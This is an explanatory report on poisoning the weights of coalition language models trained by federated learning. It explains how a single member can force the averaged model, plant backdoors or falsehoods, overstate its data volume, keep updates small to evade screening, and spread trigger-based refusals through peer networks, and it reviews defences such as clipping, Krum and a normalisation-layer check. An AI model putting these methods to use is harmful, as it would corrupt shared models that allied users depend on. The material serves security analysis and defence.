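# Poisoned weights in coalition language models: disruption, misinformation and detection

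## What is a coalition language model, and what does poisoning its weights mean?

A coalition language model is a text-predicting program that several states or institutions train together without sharing their data. The result of training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Members send one another these weights rather than their documents. This general technique is called federated learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as decentralised training in which participants exchange model updates without pooling their data.

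A member poisons the shared model when it sends back harmful weights and the coalition merges them with those from honest members. The merged model may then fail generally, or it may work well and give false answers only where the attacker wants them.

### Why allies would exchange weights and not data

Military data are hard to pool, even among allies. *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes incompatible networks, conflicting classification rules and national restrictions so numerous that staff track them in "enormous spreadsheets". The report covers decision-support software, not joint model training, but the same obstacles would apply to assembling a common training set. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues,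 2025), from the Korean university KAIST and the defence institute KIDA, adds a reason to build a shared model, which is that it could draw on each nation's own battlefield environments, weapon systems and threat intelligence.

The documents could also stay outside the model, which would look them up when a question arrives. That does not help if the documents are not allowed to leave the building, as *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) points out for the American nuclear weapons laboratories.

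Vassilev and colleagues warn that an outsider can sometimes extract training data from a finished model, even if the training itself kept the data confidential. Exchanging weights instead of text therefore reduces what the members reveal, but it is hard to say in advance by how much. The more important drawback for poisoning is that members can't read one another's training text, so they can't check it for lies.

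### One round of training

Lee and colleagues divide the process into four stages, which repeat until the model stops improving. Each member receives the same model, trains its copy on its private data, and sends the changed weights back. In the last stage, called aggregation, the coalition combines the returned weights into one model, usually by taking a weighted average.

Write *w* for the shared weights at the start of a round and *wᵢ* for the weights that member *i* sends back. The difference, Δᵢ = *wᵢ* − *w*, is that member's update. The new shared model is then

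*w*(new) = *w* + *p₁*Δ₁ + *p₂*Δ₂ + … + *pₙ*Δₙ

where the shares *p* add up to one and commonly follow the amount of data each member trained on. Take a single weight that stands at 0.50 when the round begins, and suppose that three members with equal shares return 0.52, 0.49 and 0.55. The new value is 0.52. The same sum runs over every weight in the model.

We can't tell from the number 0.55 alone why the third member arrived at it. Its documents may be in another language, or cover a region the others rarely write about. Members' data nearly always differ in such ways (the literature calls the data heterogeneous, or "non-IID"), so honest updates differ too, and an odd-looking update is weak evidence of bad intent.

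RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here’s a Multilateral Alternative* (2026) traces the method to a 2017 proposal for training on data held in mobile phones. *Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) contrasts those millions of phones with a consortium of fewer, much larger "sovereign nodes" whose hardware differs from one to the next. This difference matters for engineering, but also for security, because with equal shares one phone in a million contributes a millionth of the average, while one state in three contributes a third.

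### Who averages, and what travels

Carlson describes two arrangements for averaging the members' weights. In federated averaging, the members only train, and a central server collects all the weights, combines them and manages the result. In swarm learning, the members send weights directly to one another and a randomly chosen member combines them, while the server only coordinates. Swarm learning seems to suit equals better, but the member combining the weights needs enough memory to hold several copies of the model. For a model of 70 billion weights, Carlson gives about 130 gigabytes per copy (the slide lists 32-bit numbers, though the figure fits 16-bit ones). The laboratories therefore use the central server for their larger models.

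The members need not exchange the whole model either. A common economy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, the adapter. Where the original model multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W*, the adapted model uses

*W* + *BA*

Here *W* is the frozen matrix, with *d* rows and *k* columns. *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, so the product *BA* has the same shape as *W*. The rank, *r*, is small. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, *W* holds about 16.8 million numbers, and the adapter matrices *A* and *B* together hold 131,072, less than one per cent as many. Members who start from the same *W* need to exchange only *A* and *B*.

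This saving complicates the averaging. If the server averages the *A* matrices and the *B* matrices separately, the product of the two averages is generally not the average of the products. For example, using single numbers in place of matrices, if one member sends *B* = 1 and *A* = 1 and another sends *B* = 3 and *A* = 3, their products are 1 and 9, which average 5. But *B* and *A* each average 2, and the product of those averages is 4. An adapter-based coalition may therefore end up with a model that is not quite the average of its members' contributions, even when everyone is honest.

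### Existing projects

The best-documented security project is Chandler, a prototype that links the Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories in the United States. insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* reported the announcement in December 2025. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* reports that the laboratories work under a memorandum of understanding. At each phase of training, according to the same article, the software exchanges weights among the three sites, averages them and sends out the result. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, the project aims to shorten nuclear deterrence modernisation cycles, which take more than a decade.

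According to Carlson's slides of August 2026, the team continued training Meta's open-weight Llama models at sizes of 1, 8 and 70 billion weights. It compared federated with ordinary training on about 2 billion tokens (word fragments) of public scientific papers, split three ways. It also has real laboratory data, including an initial set of about 150 million tokens from Sandia. The federated run of the 8-billion-weight model took 28 hours over eight rounds, compared with 45 hours for training on all the data in one place. The federated run of the 70-billion-weight model was still unfinished. Carlson's lessons concern memory, reliability and synchronisation, not hostile participants. That may be reasonable for three laboratories under one agency of one government, but a coalition of states could not assume that no participant is hostile.

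The clearest public case of a language model trained this way across borders is Project Tapestry, run by the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports that by 1 September 2026 four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) explains that in one of the two proofs of concept, BharatGen, which the Indian government backs, trained jointly with Monash University in Australia. The results are AI Alliance's own account, and the announcements don't give model sizes or mention any test with a dishonest member.

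Two of the engineering findings still bear on poisoning. With the total amount of training fixed, halving the number of merges between sites made the result about a third worse. A coalition that wants a good model will therefore tend to merge often, and each merge is another chance for a harmful update to enter. The Indian site, which had more computing power and network capacity, also finished its data early and took in only a couple of updates from its Australian peer, so the two sites would have been quite unevenly exposed to a bad partner.

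Other plans are less advanced or less similar. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of a 27B EURO STACK LLM Using SYNNQ Pulse* is only a plan for training a 27-billion-weight European model across scattered computing centres. OpenEuroLLM, a European project, promises to publish its data, which removes the central difficulty because anyone could then inspect the training text. Jiang's group at China's National University of Defense Technology has surveyed the feasibility and security of federated training (Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Large Language Models*), so interest extends beyond Washington's partners.

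The most direct policy proposal is a RAND commentary of July 2026, which urges Australia to lead a cross-border federated model for the Indo-Pacific to work on cyber incidents, disinformation, financial security and maritime surveillance. It does not specify a language model. It describes federated learning as a technique for "trusted partners" but does not discuss what happens if a partner proves untrustworthy, even though a member might want a blind spot in a shared detector of disinformation or suspicious shipping.

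Defence researchers had studied that problem years earlier, before language models were the concern. DAIS, a US-UK research programme, brought together IBM, the US Army Research Laboratory and Princeton University. DAIS's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning* reports that one participant could manipulate its weights so that the global model misclassified chosen inputs, while the attack stayed hard to notice. The researchers repeated the test in a peer-to-peer setting, and also examined colluding attackers and a defence that limits how much any update can change. The experiments used classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories, and DAIS rates the work at readiness level 3, an early stage. The results establish that the coalition threat is real for some models, but not how well they carry over to a system that writes free text.

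### Two scenarios for a military coalition

Lee and colleagues describe four threats to a federated military language model. A member could extract secrets by questioning the model repeatedly, or use the shared model without contributing real data. A member could also disrupt the system or spread misinformation through what it contributes to the model.

In the disruption scenario, the attackers first collect the allied models' updates as a baseline. They then insert prompts crafted to look legitimate while introducing small reasoning errors about missions, equipment or conflicts. They refine these errors by comparing the combined model with a private version, and the resulting biases spread and make the model less reliable. The attackers aim to create "tactical blindspots". In the misinformation scenario, they mix false claims into training text, where the claims blend with genuine content,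 and alter local datasets and weights. Experts help make the claims credible. Once the poisoned updates have passed through the federation, the model may hide warnings, distort an adversary's profile or mislead planners.

Lee and colleagues call all of this prompt injection, but the label does not fit, because a prompt by itself changes no weights. Someone who types a misleading instruction into a finished model may get a bad answer, but the next user, in a new conversation, gets the same model as before. For an error to spread through a federation, somebody has to train on it or write it into the weights. The paper's own background section defines prompt injection as interference with a model after deployment and contrasts it with tampering with training data, which is what the paper's misinformation scenario describes. The scenarios make sense if one reads them as poisoning.

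The word "disruption" is also ambiguous. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish an availability breakdown, in which users lose timely and reliable access to the system's outputs or functions, from an integrity violation, in which the system produces what the attacker wants. A model that no longer writes sensible text has had an availability breakdown, while subtle errors about equipment are integrity violations, regardless of the term Lee and colleagues use. The distinction matters for detection because routine performance measurements usually reveal poisoning that ruins overall performance but may miss a few wrong answers on one topic.

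The paper is a perspective piece that reports no experiment, so it has limited value as evidence. It gives no figures for how many false documents an attack would need or how often the model would repeat their claims, but it plausibly describes what an attacker inside a military coalition would want.

### Prompt injection, data poisoning and model poisoning

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives clearer terms. Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with its designer's instructions. For example, if an analyst asks for a summary of a captured document that contains an instruction to omit a paragraph, the model may obey that instruction. The attacker needs access to what the model reads and does not change its weights. In data poisoning the attacker controls part of the training data, while in model poisoning the attacker controls the model's parameters.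 The taxonomy expressly includes under model poisoning a participant in federated learning who sends malicious local updates.

In a coalition, data poisoning and model poisoning are hard to tell apart. One member may train in the normal way on corrupted text, and another may alter its weights directly. The server receives only a long list of numbers from each, with no record of how it was produced. It therefore makes sense to count any harmful update as model poisoning and to treat corrupted text as one way of producing it. The origin still matters for an investigation, because corrupted text leaves files on the member's machines that an inspector could in principle find.

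Some poisoning creates a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 experiment on image classifiers. The experimenters added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, after which the classifier assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen category. With a language model, the trigger may be a word, a phrase or a whole topic. Researchers measure such attacks by their success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended.

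A backdoor is hard to find by testing because its trigger is normally rare, so a model that has one may still answer a thousand ordinary questions well. The rarity also constrains the attacker, who must get the trigger into the model's input at the right moment, unless it is a topic that users will raise unprompted. A planted falsehood, meaning a false claim trained or edited into the model, doesn't need a trigger. Without one, it reaches everyone who asks about the subject, including testers.

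The taxonomy has no category that quite fits a coalition language model. It discusses malicious participants in federated learning under predictive systems, mostly classifiers. Under generative systems, it treats model poisoning mainly as a supply-chain problem, in which a developer adopts a foundation model that somebody else has tampered with. In a coalition, the untrusted supplier takes part in the training itself and contributes again every round. Vassilev and colleagues say that many attacks on predictive systems, including model poisoning, also apply to generative ones, so the older results are a fair starting point. But the size of an effect in an image classifier is weak evidence of its size in a model with 70 billion weights.

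### The threat model

A threat model states who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. Here, the attacker is a member that appears to follow the protocol. It accepts the shared model, returns weights of the right shape on time, and attends the meetings. It controls its own training text and its own update. It sees the shared model at every round, but not the other members' data. Vassilev and colleagues would call this a gray-box attack, meaning that the attacker has partial knowledge of the system.

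A member could come to behave like this in at least three ways. Its government may have decided on it. An employee with access to the data or the training code may be acting alone or for someone else. Or an intruder may have taken over the member's server, making the member itself a victim; the diagram by Lee and colleagues labels the dangerous participants as potentially compromised servers. The updates could look identical in all three cases, but the coalition's prospects would be very different. A government can keep an operation going for years, pay experts to make it convincing and refuse an inspection, whereas a member whose server was broken into has good reason to open its logs.

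The host of the aggregation server is in a stronger position than any of them because, in the division of labour that Carlson describes, the server combines all the updates and all traffic passes through it. An ordinary member can only add its update to a sum. Unless the coalition installs further safeguards, the host can read every update, leave one out, change the sum, or send different models to different members. A state that offers to provide the server is therefore asking for trust that the others do not ask for themselves.

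Swarm learning has no permanent aggregator, but a member still fills that role in each round. If one of three members is malicious and the aggregator is picked at random each round, that member does the combining in about one round out of three. Over the eight rounds in the Sandia comparison, the probability that it is never picked is (2/3)⁸, or about 4 per cent.

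## How far can one member move the shared model?

In a single round, a member's influence depends on its share of the average and on the size of the update it sends. Write *p* for the malicious member's share, *a* for its update to some weight, and *h* for the average of the honest members' updates to the same weight. The averaging formula then becomes

change in the shared weight = (1 − *p*)*h* + *pa*

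With five equal members, *p* is 0.2. Suppose each of the four honest members sends +0.10 and the fifth wants the weight to fall by 0.20. The five updates must add up to −1.00. The honest ones add up to +0.40, so the fifth has to send −1.40. That is fourteen times the size of an honest update, and anyone who compares the five numbers will notice it.

A common defence is to limit every update to 0.10 in either direction. If the coalition does this, the fifth member can send an update no lower than −0.10, and the weight still rises by 0.06, so training slows but continues in the right direction.

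The limit helps much less with a weight that the honest members have no reason to change. Here *h* is zero, so the same permitted update of −0.10 lowers the shared weight by 0.02. The honest members don't move it back, so after twenty such rounds it has fallen by 0.40, although no update was larger than an honest one. Even half that fall would have required a conspicuous update of −1.40 in the first case.

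### Why rare inputs are the easier target

General damage resembles the first case. To make a model worse at ordinary questions, an attacker has to move weights that everyone's data help to set, and the honest members' training counteracts the change in every round. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) also treats general damage as the harder goal, because the attack has to affect arbitrary inputs. A backdoor only has to change the answer to inputs that honest data hardly contain, so honest training has few errors on them to correct.

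In a real model, no weight serves only one rare phrase, so the attacker changes a combination of many weights. This combination is a direction in the space of all weights, chosen to matter a great deal for the rare input and little for the rest. The formula holds along such a direction too. But the direction always has some effect on other inputs, so honest training will disturb the backdoor somewhat. *When the Aggregator Cheats*, a 2026 study of federated question answering, offers some support for this. It reports that a few further steps of honest training gradually weakened a backdoor tied to the meaning of a question, and contrasts this with earlier backdoors tied to rare words. Ordinary meanings come up in honest data far more often than rare words do.

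The same reasoning suggests that a falsehood should be easier to plant when only the attacker has documents on the subject than when every member does.

### Complete control of an average

Without a limit on size, one member can do far more than nudge the model. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single participant can force any linear combination of updates to equal whatever it likes. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant that may behave arbitrarily, through malice or malfunction.) The proof takes one line. If the attacker wants the change to be *u*, it solves the formula for its own update:

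*a* = [*u* − (1 − *p*)*h*] / *p*

This has a solution for every *u* as long as *p* is not zero. Changing the members' shares therefore doesn't help unless the dishonest member's share is zero, which would require the server to know who it is. The solution also exists for all weights at once, so the attacker could replace the entire shared model with one of its own. Exchanging adapters instead of full models doesn't prevent this. The server still averages the numbers in *A* and *B*, so the attacker can choose both and therefore their product.

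The proof favours the attacker by assuming that it knows the averaging rule, that it sees the others' updates before sending its own, and that the server accepts an update of any size. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a survey, points out that a participant normally can't see the others' updates, but can estimate their sum from the previous round, since it knows its own contribution and the resulting model. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. If the fifth member in the example misjudges the honest average by 0.02, the shared weight misses its target by only 0.016.

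The assumption about size matters more. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that averaging cancelled out a backdoor that came only from training on poisoned data, while a deliberately enlarged update survived and took effect in a single round. Such updates are usually easy to spot, and *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) notes that limiting their size defends against them. In the experiments of *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), making the malicious weights five or ten times larger raised the attack success rate only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy, which could reveal the attack. Blanchard and colleagues proposed replacing averaging with a rule called Krum, which selects an update close to its neighbours and needs at least five members to tolerate one attacker.

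### One state in five and one phone in a thousand

Put the malicious member into a network of 1,000 phones with equal shares, where the other 999 each send +0.10. To bring the average to −0.20 it would have to send about −300, or roughly 3,000 times the honest size. Under the limit of 0.10 it could lower the average only from 0.10 to 0.0998. Even where nobody pushes back, it would need some 4,000 rounds to move a weight by 0.40, compared with twenty in the coalition of five. (The server usually picks a small fraction of the phones for each round. A given phone then takes part less often but has a larger share when it does, so the average pace stays the same.)

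Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them at Google, used this difference to argue that the literature had exaggerated the danger. Many experiments let the attacker control a quarter of the participants, which for a keyboard app with a billion installations would mean 250 million phones. They considered a share of 0.1 per cent realistic for an attacker who only corrupts data, and 0.01 per cent for one who breaks into devices and alters the updates. At those shares, with plain averaging, the first attacker reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 2 percentage points on three benchmark datasets and the second by 3.7 to 10. They call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence, which seems generous given the second attacker's results. A loss of ten points from one participant in ten thousand is to be expected if nothing limits the size of an update.

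Each member of a five-state coalition makes up 20 per cent of the participants from the day it joins. According to the figures in *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), an attacker seeking that share of a network with 1,000 honest devices would have to add 251 fake ones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues considered small federations of institutions, up to about a hundred banks or hospitals, and thought them fairly safe. In their tests with 50 participants, corrupted data did no general damage even under plain averaging. They also argued that altered updates were unlikely, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. This argument is reasonable for outsiders who would have to break in, but it applies poorly to a coalition member that has decided to cheat, since that member maintains its own software and a contract between states is hard to enforce. Their tests also measured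 the overall accuracy of classifiers, so they don't rule out backdoors.

Their explanation of why corrupting the data is weaker than writing the update directly does apply here. An update computed from data can only take values that some data would produce. For example, if a function returns the larger of two numbers, its slope with respect to either is 0 or 1, whatever the data. Someone who writes the update directly can use any number in place of that slope.

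The closest measurements for a handful of institutions come from medicine. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used the real divisions of three patient datasets, one among four hospitals and two among six hospitals or regions. When the members' updates were simply averaged with equal shares, a single attacker lowered performance by between 6.6 and 9.4 percentage points, averaged over several attacks and every possible attacker. The number of members is realistic for a coalition, but the models were linear, far simpler than a language model, and the attacks aimed at general damage.

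### When members declare their own data volumes

So far every member has had an equal share, but *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) sets shares by data volume. This makes statistical sense because an update based on more data is usually less noisy. When every member was honest, weighting by data volume improved the results in Malkani's three federations by 3.4, 0.6 and 5.2 points.

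It also gives the largest member more power to do harm. Malkani separated this harm from the loss of the member's honest data by training once without that member and comparing the results. The table shows the damage from an attack by the largest member, after subtracting the effect of losing its data.

| Federation | Largest participant's share of data | Damage with equal shares | Damage with shares by volume |
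|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 4 hospitals | 41% | 7.2 points | 15.7 points |
| Breast cancer, 6 regions | 29% | 18.8 points | 25.8 points |
| Skin lesions, 6 centres | 53% | 8.5 points | 17.6 points |

Malkani assumed that every member reports its data volume truthfully. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) points out that the server has no effective way to check, because the data are private. If the five members hold equal amounts but the fifth declares four times as much as each of the others, its share rises from a fifth to a half. Under the limit of 0.10, it now cancels the four honest members completely, so the weight does not move. Where the others don't push, it moves the weight by 0.05 a round. Without the limit, it can bring the average to −0.20 by sending −0.50, which is five times the size of an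 honest contribution, instead of the fourteen times it would need with a truthful declaration. A dishonest member can therefore change how the server treats its contribution as well as the contribution itself. *Federated Learning* (2021), an overview from signal processing, considers this problem peculiar to this kind of training.

Shi and colleagues tested a modest version with 20 participants training an image classifier. The attackers held 100 images each and the honest participants 2,500, but all declared similar amounts. With eight attackers, accuracy fell by about 20 per cent even when either of two published screening rules was in use. The researchers chose this version because a participant that claimed far more data than the others would arouse suspicion. Such a claim may stand out among similar devices, but one state could quite plausibly have an archive many times larger than another's.

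A coalition can avoid the problem by fixing each member's share in its founding agreement, though this lowers the model's quality somewhat if the members' data volumes are unequal. Older proofs of robustness offer little reassurance, because Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2021) observe in *Towards Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* that earlier work either ignored unequal volumes or assumed that the server knew the correct shares in advance.

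### Diluted poison in a language model

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on dilution in language models. Ten members spent 100 rounds jointly training adapters for two open 7-billion-weight models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to answer factual questions. Some members' data contained backdoor examples.

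To follow the backdoor into the shared model, Zhao and colleagues borrowed an idea from signal processing. They subtract the average update of the clean members from that of the affected members and take the result as the backdoor direction. They then split the merged update Δ into a part *P* that lies along this direction and the remainder, and compute

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖*P*‖² / ‖Δ − *P*‖²

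where the double bars denote length. If the part along the backdoor direction has length 1 and the remainder has length 3, the ratio is 1/9. One has to know which members are affected to calculate it, so it serves to study an attack in the laboratory and could not raise an alarm in a working coalition.

The ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined slowly. At first the model rarely gives the output the attacker wants on the backdoor examples, so training on them produces large corrections in the same direction. Once the model has learned the backdoor, little remains to correct, and the affected members' updates come to resemble everyone else's. The backdoor is still in the weights after the ratio declines, so a coalition that begins to inspect updates late in training may find nothing unusual.

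The peak came sooner as more members were affected. It also rose until half were affected, then fell. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to the measurement, because the average used for comparison becomes unreliable when few clean members remain.

The attack succeeded far more often when more members were affected. When a tenth of each affected member's data was poisoned, the attack success rate was below 1 per cent with one affected member out of ten and above 60 per cent with four. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed fairly stable.

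Dilution partly explains the first figure. Nine tenths of the affected member's examples were clean, so most of its update concerned the ordinary task, and averaging then divided the backdoor part by ten. Without opposing updates, the remaining backdoor contributions should still have added up over 100 rounds, as in the arithmetic above. They evidently didn't add up to enough, probably because the honest members trained on the same kind of question with correct answers, which also teaches the model to answer correctly when an extra word appears. Success is also all or nothing for each question, so the weights may have moved some way towards the backdoor without changing the answers.

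When all ten members held some poisoned data, poisoning 2 per cent of the total was enough for a success rate above 70 per cent, and from 6 per cent upwards the rate levelled off near 95 per cent. Averaging offers no protection here, because if all ten members shift in the same direction by the same amount, the average shifts by that amount too. The comparison with a single affected member is imperfect. Assuming equal amounts of data, one member with a tenth of its data poisoned accounts for only 1 per cent of the total, so that case had less poison as well as less spread. But four such members account for 4 per cent, and 2 per cent spread across all ten did at least comparable damage. An outsider who contaminated a public source that several allies use might therefore achieve more than a member that poisoned only its own archive.

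The figure below 1 per cent does not measure the risk from one hostile member, because Zhao and colleagues treat every member as honest. The affected members have picked up bad data without knowing it, train normally and send the resulting update. *FedGraph* (2026), a study of defences for federated language models, lists what a malicious member can control, including the proportion of poisoned examples, the training procedure and the update it uploads. In the single-member case, only a tenth of the member's data was poisoned and its update counted for only a tenth of the average. An attacker can poison more of its data, and can increase its influence on the average by enlarging its update or overstating how much data it has. In a coalition of five, its share is already a fifth before it does either.

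*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) argues that an attacker acting alone has to use more poison, which makes the attack easier to detect, and that the model may forget the backdoor as it learns from the other members. A lone member that wants to stay hidden therefore can't use all the power that the linear-average result gives it, and may have to keep contributing small harmful updates throughout training.

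## How can poisoned weights disrupt the system?

A member that wants to disrupt a coalition language model can make all the model's answers somewhat worse. It can make the model refuse or write gibberish when a particular trigger appears in the question. It can also make the model keep writing until it reaches its length limit, which uses up computing capacity that other users need.

How the damage is discovered depends on its type. Routine measurements can show a general loss of quality within a round or two. A triggered failure stays hidden until a user's question contains the trigger. Runaway output shows up as extra load on the servers, probably within minutes.

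### General loss of quality

A language model learns by predicting the next token. If the training text reads "The convoy left at dawn", a training step raises the probability of "dawn" after "The convoy left at" and lowers the probability of every other token. A malicious member can leave the input text unchanged but replace the correct next token with a random one. Its copy of the model then learns to give "dawn" no higher probability than an unrelated word.

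Each training step pushes the model's score for a token *v* up or down in proportion to

*t*(*v*) − *p*(*v*)

where *t*(*v*) is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others, and *p*(*v*) is the probability that the model currently gives to *v*. If the targets are random draws from a vocabulary of *V* tokens, *t*(*v*) averages 1/*V*. Tokens that the model considers likelier than that lose ground and the others gain, so the predictions flatten out towards those of a model that knows nothing about language.

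The usual measure of this damage is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives that token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

If a share *m* of all training uses random targets and the model fits the mixture as well as possible, the correct token keeps at least 1 − *m* times its former probability. Perplexity therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *m*), which is an increase of 25 per cent if one member in five is corrupt and 67 per cent if two in five are. This estimate assumes that corrupt members train normally on the random targets. A member that also enlarges its update can do more damage.

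In *FedLNS*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) tried this attack on 200 simulated members, 20 of whom took part in each of 200 rounds. They trained three small models from scratch: a GPT-style model on Wikipedia text, a LLaMA-style model on posts from the programming site StackOverflow, and a BERT-style model on Shakespeare. The BERT-style model fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Up to 40 per cent of the members replaced every target with a random token. In half the experiments all members had similar data, and in the other half each member had only two stretches of the text. The table gives perplexities averaged over three runs. Lower perplexity is better.

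| Model and members' data | No defence, none corrupt | No defence, 20% corrupt | No defence, 40% corrupt | FedLNS check, 40% corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, similar | 1,243 | 1,374 | 1,591 | 1,282 |
| GPT-style, different | 1,211 | 1,378 | 1,596 | 1,287 |
| BERT-style, similar | 660 | 710 | 795 | 698 |
| BERT-style, different | 576 | 673 | 732 | 658 |
| LLaMA-style, similar | 213 | 234 | 287 | 217 |
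| LLaMA-style, different | 215 | 237 | 289 | 220 |

The 20 per cent column is the closest to a coalition of five with one bad member. Without a defence, perplexity in that column rose by 8 to 17 per cent, and it rose by 20 to 35 per cent when two fifths of the members were corrupt. Both ranges are below the estimated ceilings. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens, also rose in all six settings, as expected.

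The percentages may not carry over to a model built for practical use. These models were tiny and read only 128 tokens at a time. Even before any attack, the GPT-style model had a perplexity of 1,243, which is too high for it to write usable text. The researchers scored each run at the point where its loss on test text was lowest, so the damage at the end of training may have been greater. They suggest that such attacks could make a model more likely to invent facts, but they measured only perplexity and entropy, not whether its statements were true.

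A coalition that measures perplexity on the same clean text after every merge would notice a sudden jump at once, but it would have more trouble detecting a member that has sent bad updates since the first round. Li and colleagues could compare the attacked model with one trained without attackers. A coalition trains its model only once, so it doesn't know how good the model should have become. If the model ends up 10 per cent worse than it might have been, the members will probably blame their data or training schedule, which would be reasonable given how much the merging schedule alone affected Project Tapestry's result.

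### The normalisation-layer check

FedLNS is also the name of the defence in the last column of the table. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has normalisation layers that rescale the numbers passing through it to keep them within a workable range. These layers use a learned multiplier for each number and, in some designs, a learned offset. A layer 256 numbers wide therefore has at most 512 of these learned values, compared with 65,536 in one square weight matrix of the same width. Li and colleagues expected corrupted training to leave a pattern in these few values, so that the server would not need to compare complete updates.

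The server first subtracts the normalisation values it sent out from those that each member returned. It stores the latest result for every member and leaves the shared model unchanged until it has results from half of them. For each value it then finds the median change *c* across members, and the typical distance *d* from that median. A member's own change *s* becomes

*z* = (*s* − *c*) / *d*

so a *z* of 5 means that the member moved this value five times as far from the median as is typical. Next, the server tests whether the *z* values of the current participants fit one cluster or two, with a penalty for the more complicated description. If one cluster fits better, it accepts everybody. If two do, it keeps the cluster nearer the median and averages the complete updates of the members in it.

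With 40 per cent of members corrupt, the defended models ended only 2 to 5 per cent worse than they did without attackers. In one case, that of the BERT-style model with different data, perplexity without attackers was worse with the check (644) than without it (576), possibly because the server rejected honest members whose text was unusual. Results in that setting varied so much between runs that the defended model's advantage under attack (658 against 732) is uncertain.

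Limiting the size of updates helps against a single oversized contribution, but under the 40 per cent attack it gave higher perplexity than plain averaging in all six settings. Even without attackers, it left the GPT-style model with similar data at a perplexity of 1,809 instead of 1,243. The limit presumably shrank the honest updates too, so the model learned less in the same number of rounds. It could still be useful against a backdoor, but a coalition would have to set it carefully.

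The threat model behind these results assumes an honest server and a fixed malicious minority that otherwise follows the protocol. It excludes attackers who join under several identities or re-register to erase their history, which matters little among states that know one another. It is a more serious problem that the model also excludes attackers who adjust their own normalisation values to look honest, because a government that knows about the check can be expected to try this. The tested attack made every target wrong and didn't attempt concealment, which is about as crude as such an attack can be. The mathematical analysis shows that training goes well if the server keeps malicious influence small, but it doesn't show that the check achieves this.

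The small size of some coalitions is also a problem. The server sorted 20 updates in each round, drawn from 200 members, but a coalition may have only five members. In a group that small, an honest member with documents in a different language could easily end up alone in the second cluster.

### Refusals that spread from member to member

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied how a backdoor spreads through a network without a server. Sixteen members each trained an adapter on their own examples for 24 rounds. After each round, every honest member averaged its adapter in equal parts with those of its three neighbours. One member was malicious and had trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word. The other fifteen never trained on a poisoned example.

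The researchers used two models, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and Qwen3 with 8 billion, and two public collections of instructions. Without a defence, the attacker's neighbours came to refuse between 48 and 63 per cent of requests containing the trigger, depending on the model and the data. With Llama 2 and the Alpaca instructions, the worst-affected honest member was refusing 78 per cent of these requests by the last round, compared with 5 per cent in a network without an attacker. In individual runs across all the combinations, the worst-affected honest member's average refusal rate over the last three rounds ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. Each measurement used only 20 requests per member per round, so a single refusal changed it by five percentage points.

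A simplified calculation shows how honest members became carriers. Suppose the backdoor has strength 1 in the attacker's adapter and 0 in a clean one. After the first exchange, one quarter of a neighbour's adapter comes from the attacker, so the backdoor has strength 1/4 there. In the second round, the neighbour averages in another full-strength copy, which raises the strength to at least 5/16. In the same round, the neighbour passes on its 1/4-strength adapter, and a member with no direct link to the attacker takes in a quarter of that strength, or 1/16.

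The attacker in the main experiment discarded every adapter it received, so its backdoor never weakened. If honest training did nothing to counteract the backdoor, averaging would eventually bring it to full strength in every member, because exchanges would keep changing its strength until all members matched the attacker. Honest training probably does counteract it somewhat, and 24 rounds may also have been too few for the process to finish.

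This helps to explain the contrast with the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which a single affected member had almost no effect. That member started every round from the shared model and had a tenth of the average. Here the attacker kept its own adapter at full strength and made up a quarter of whatever its neighbours averaged. The number of members in a network is therefore a poor guide to its safety if each of them listens to only a few others. (The two experiments also used different backdoors, so the figures are not strictly comparable.)

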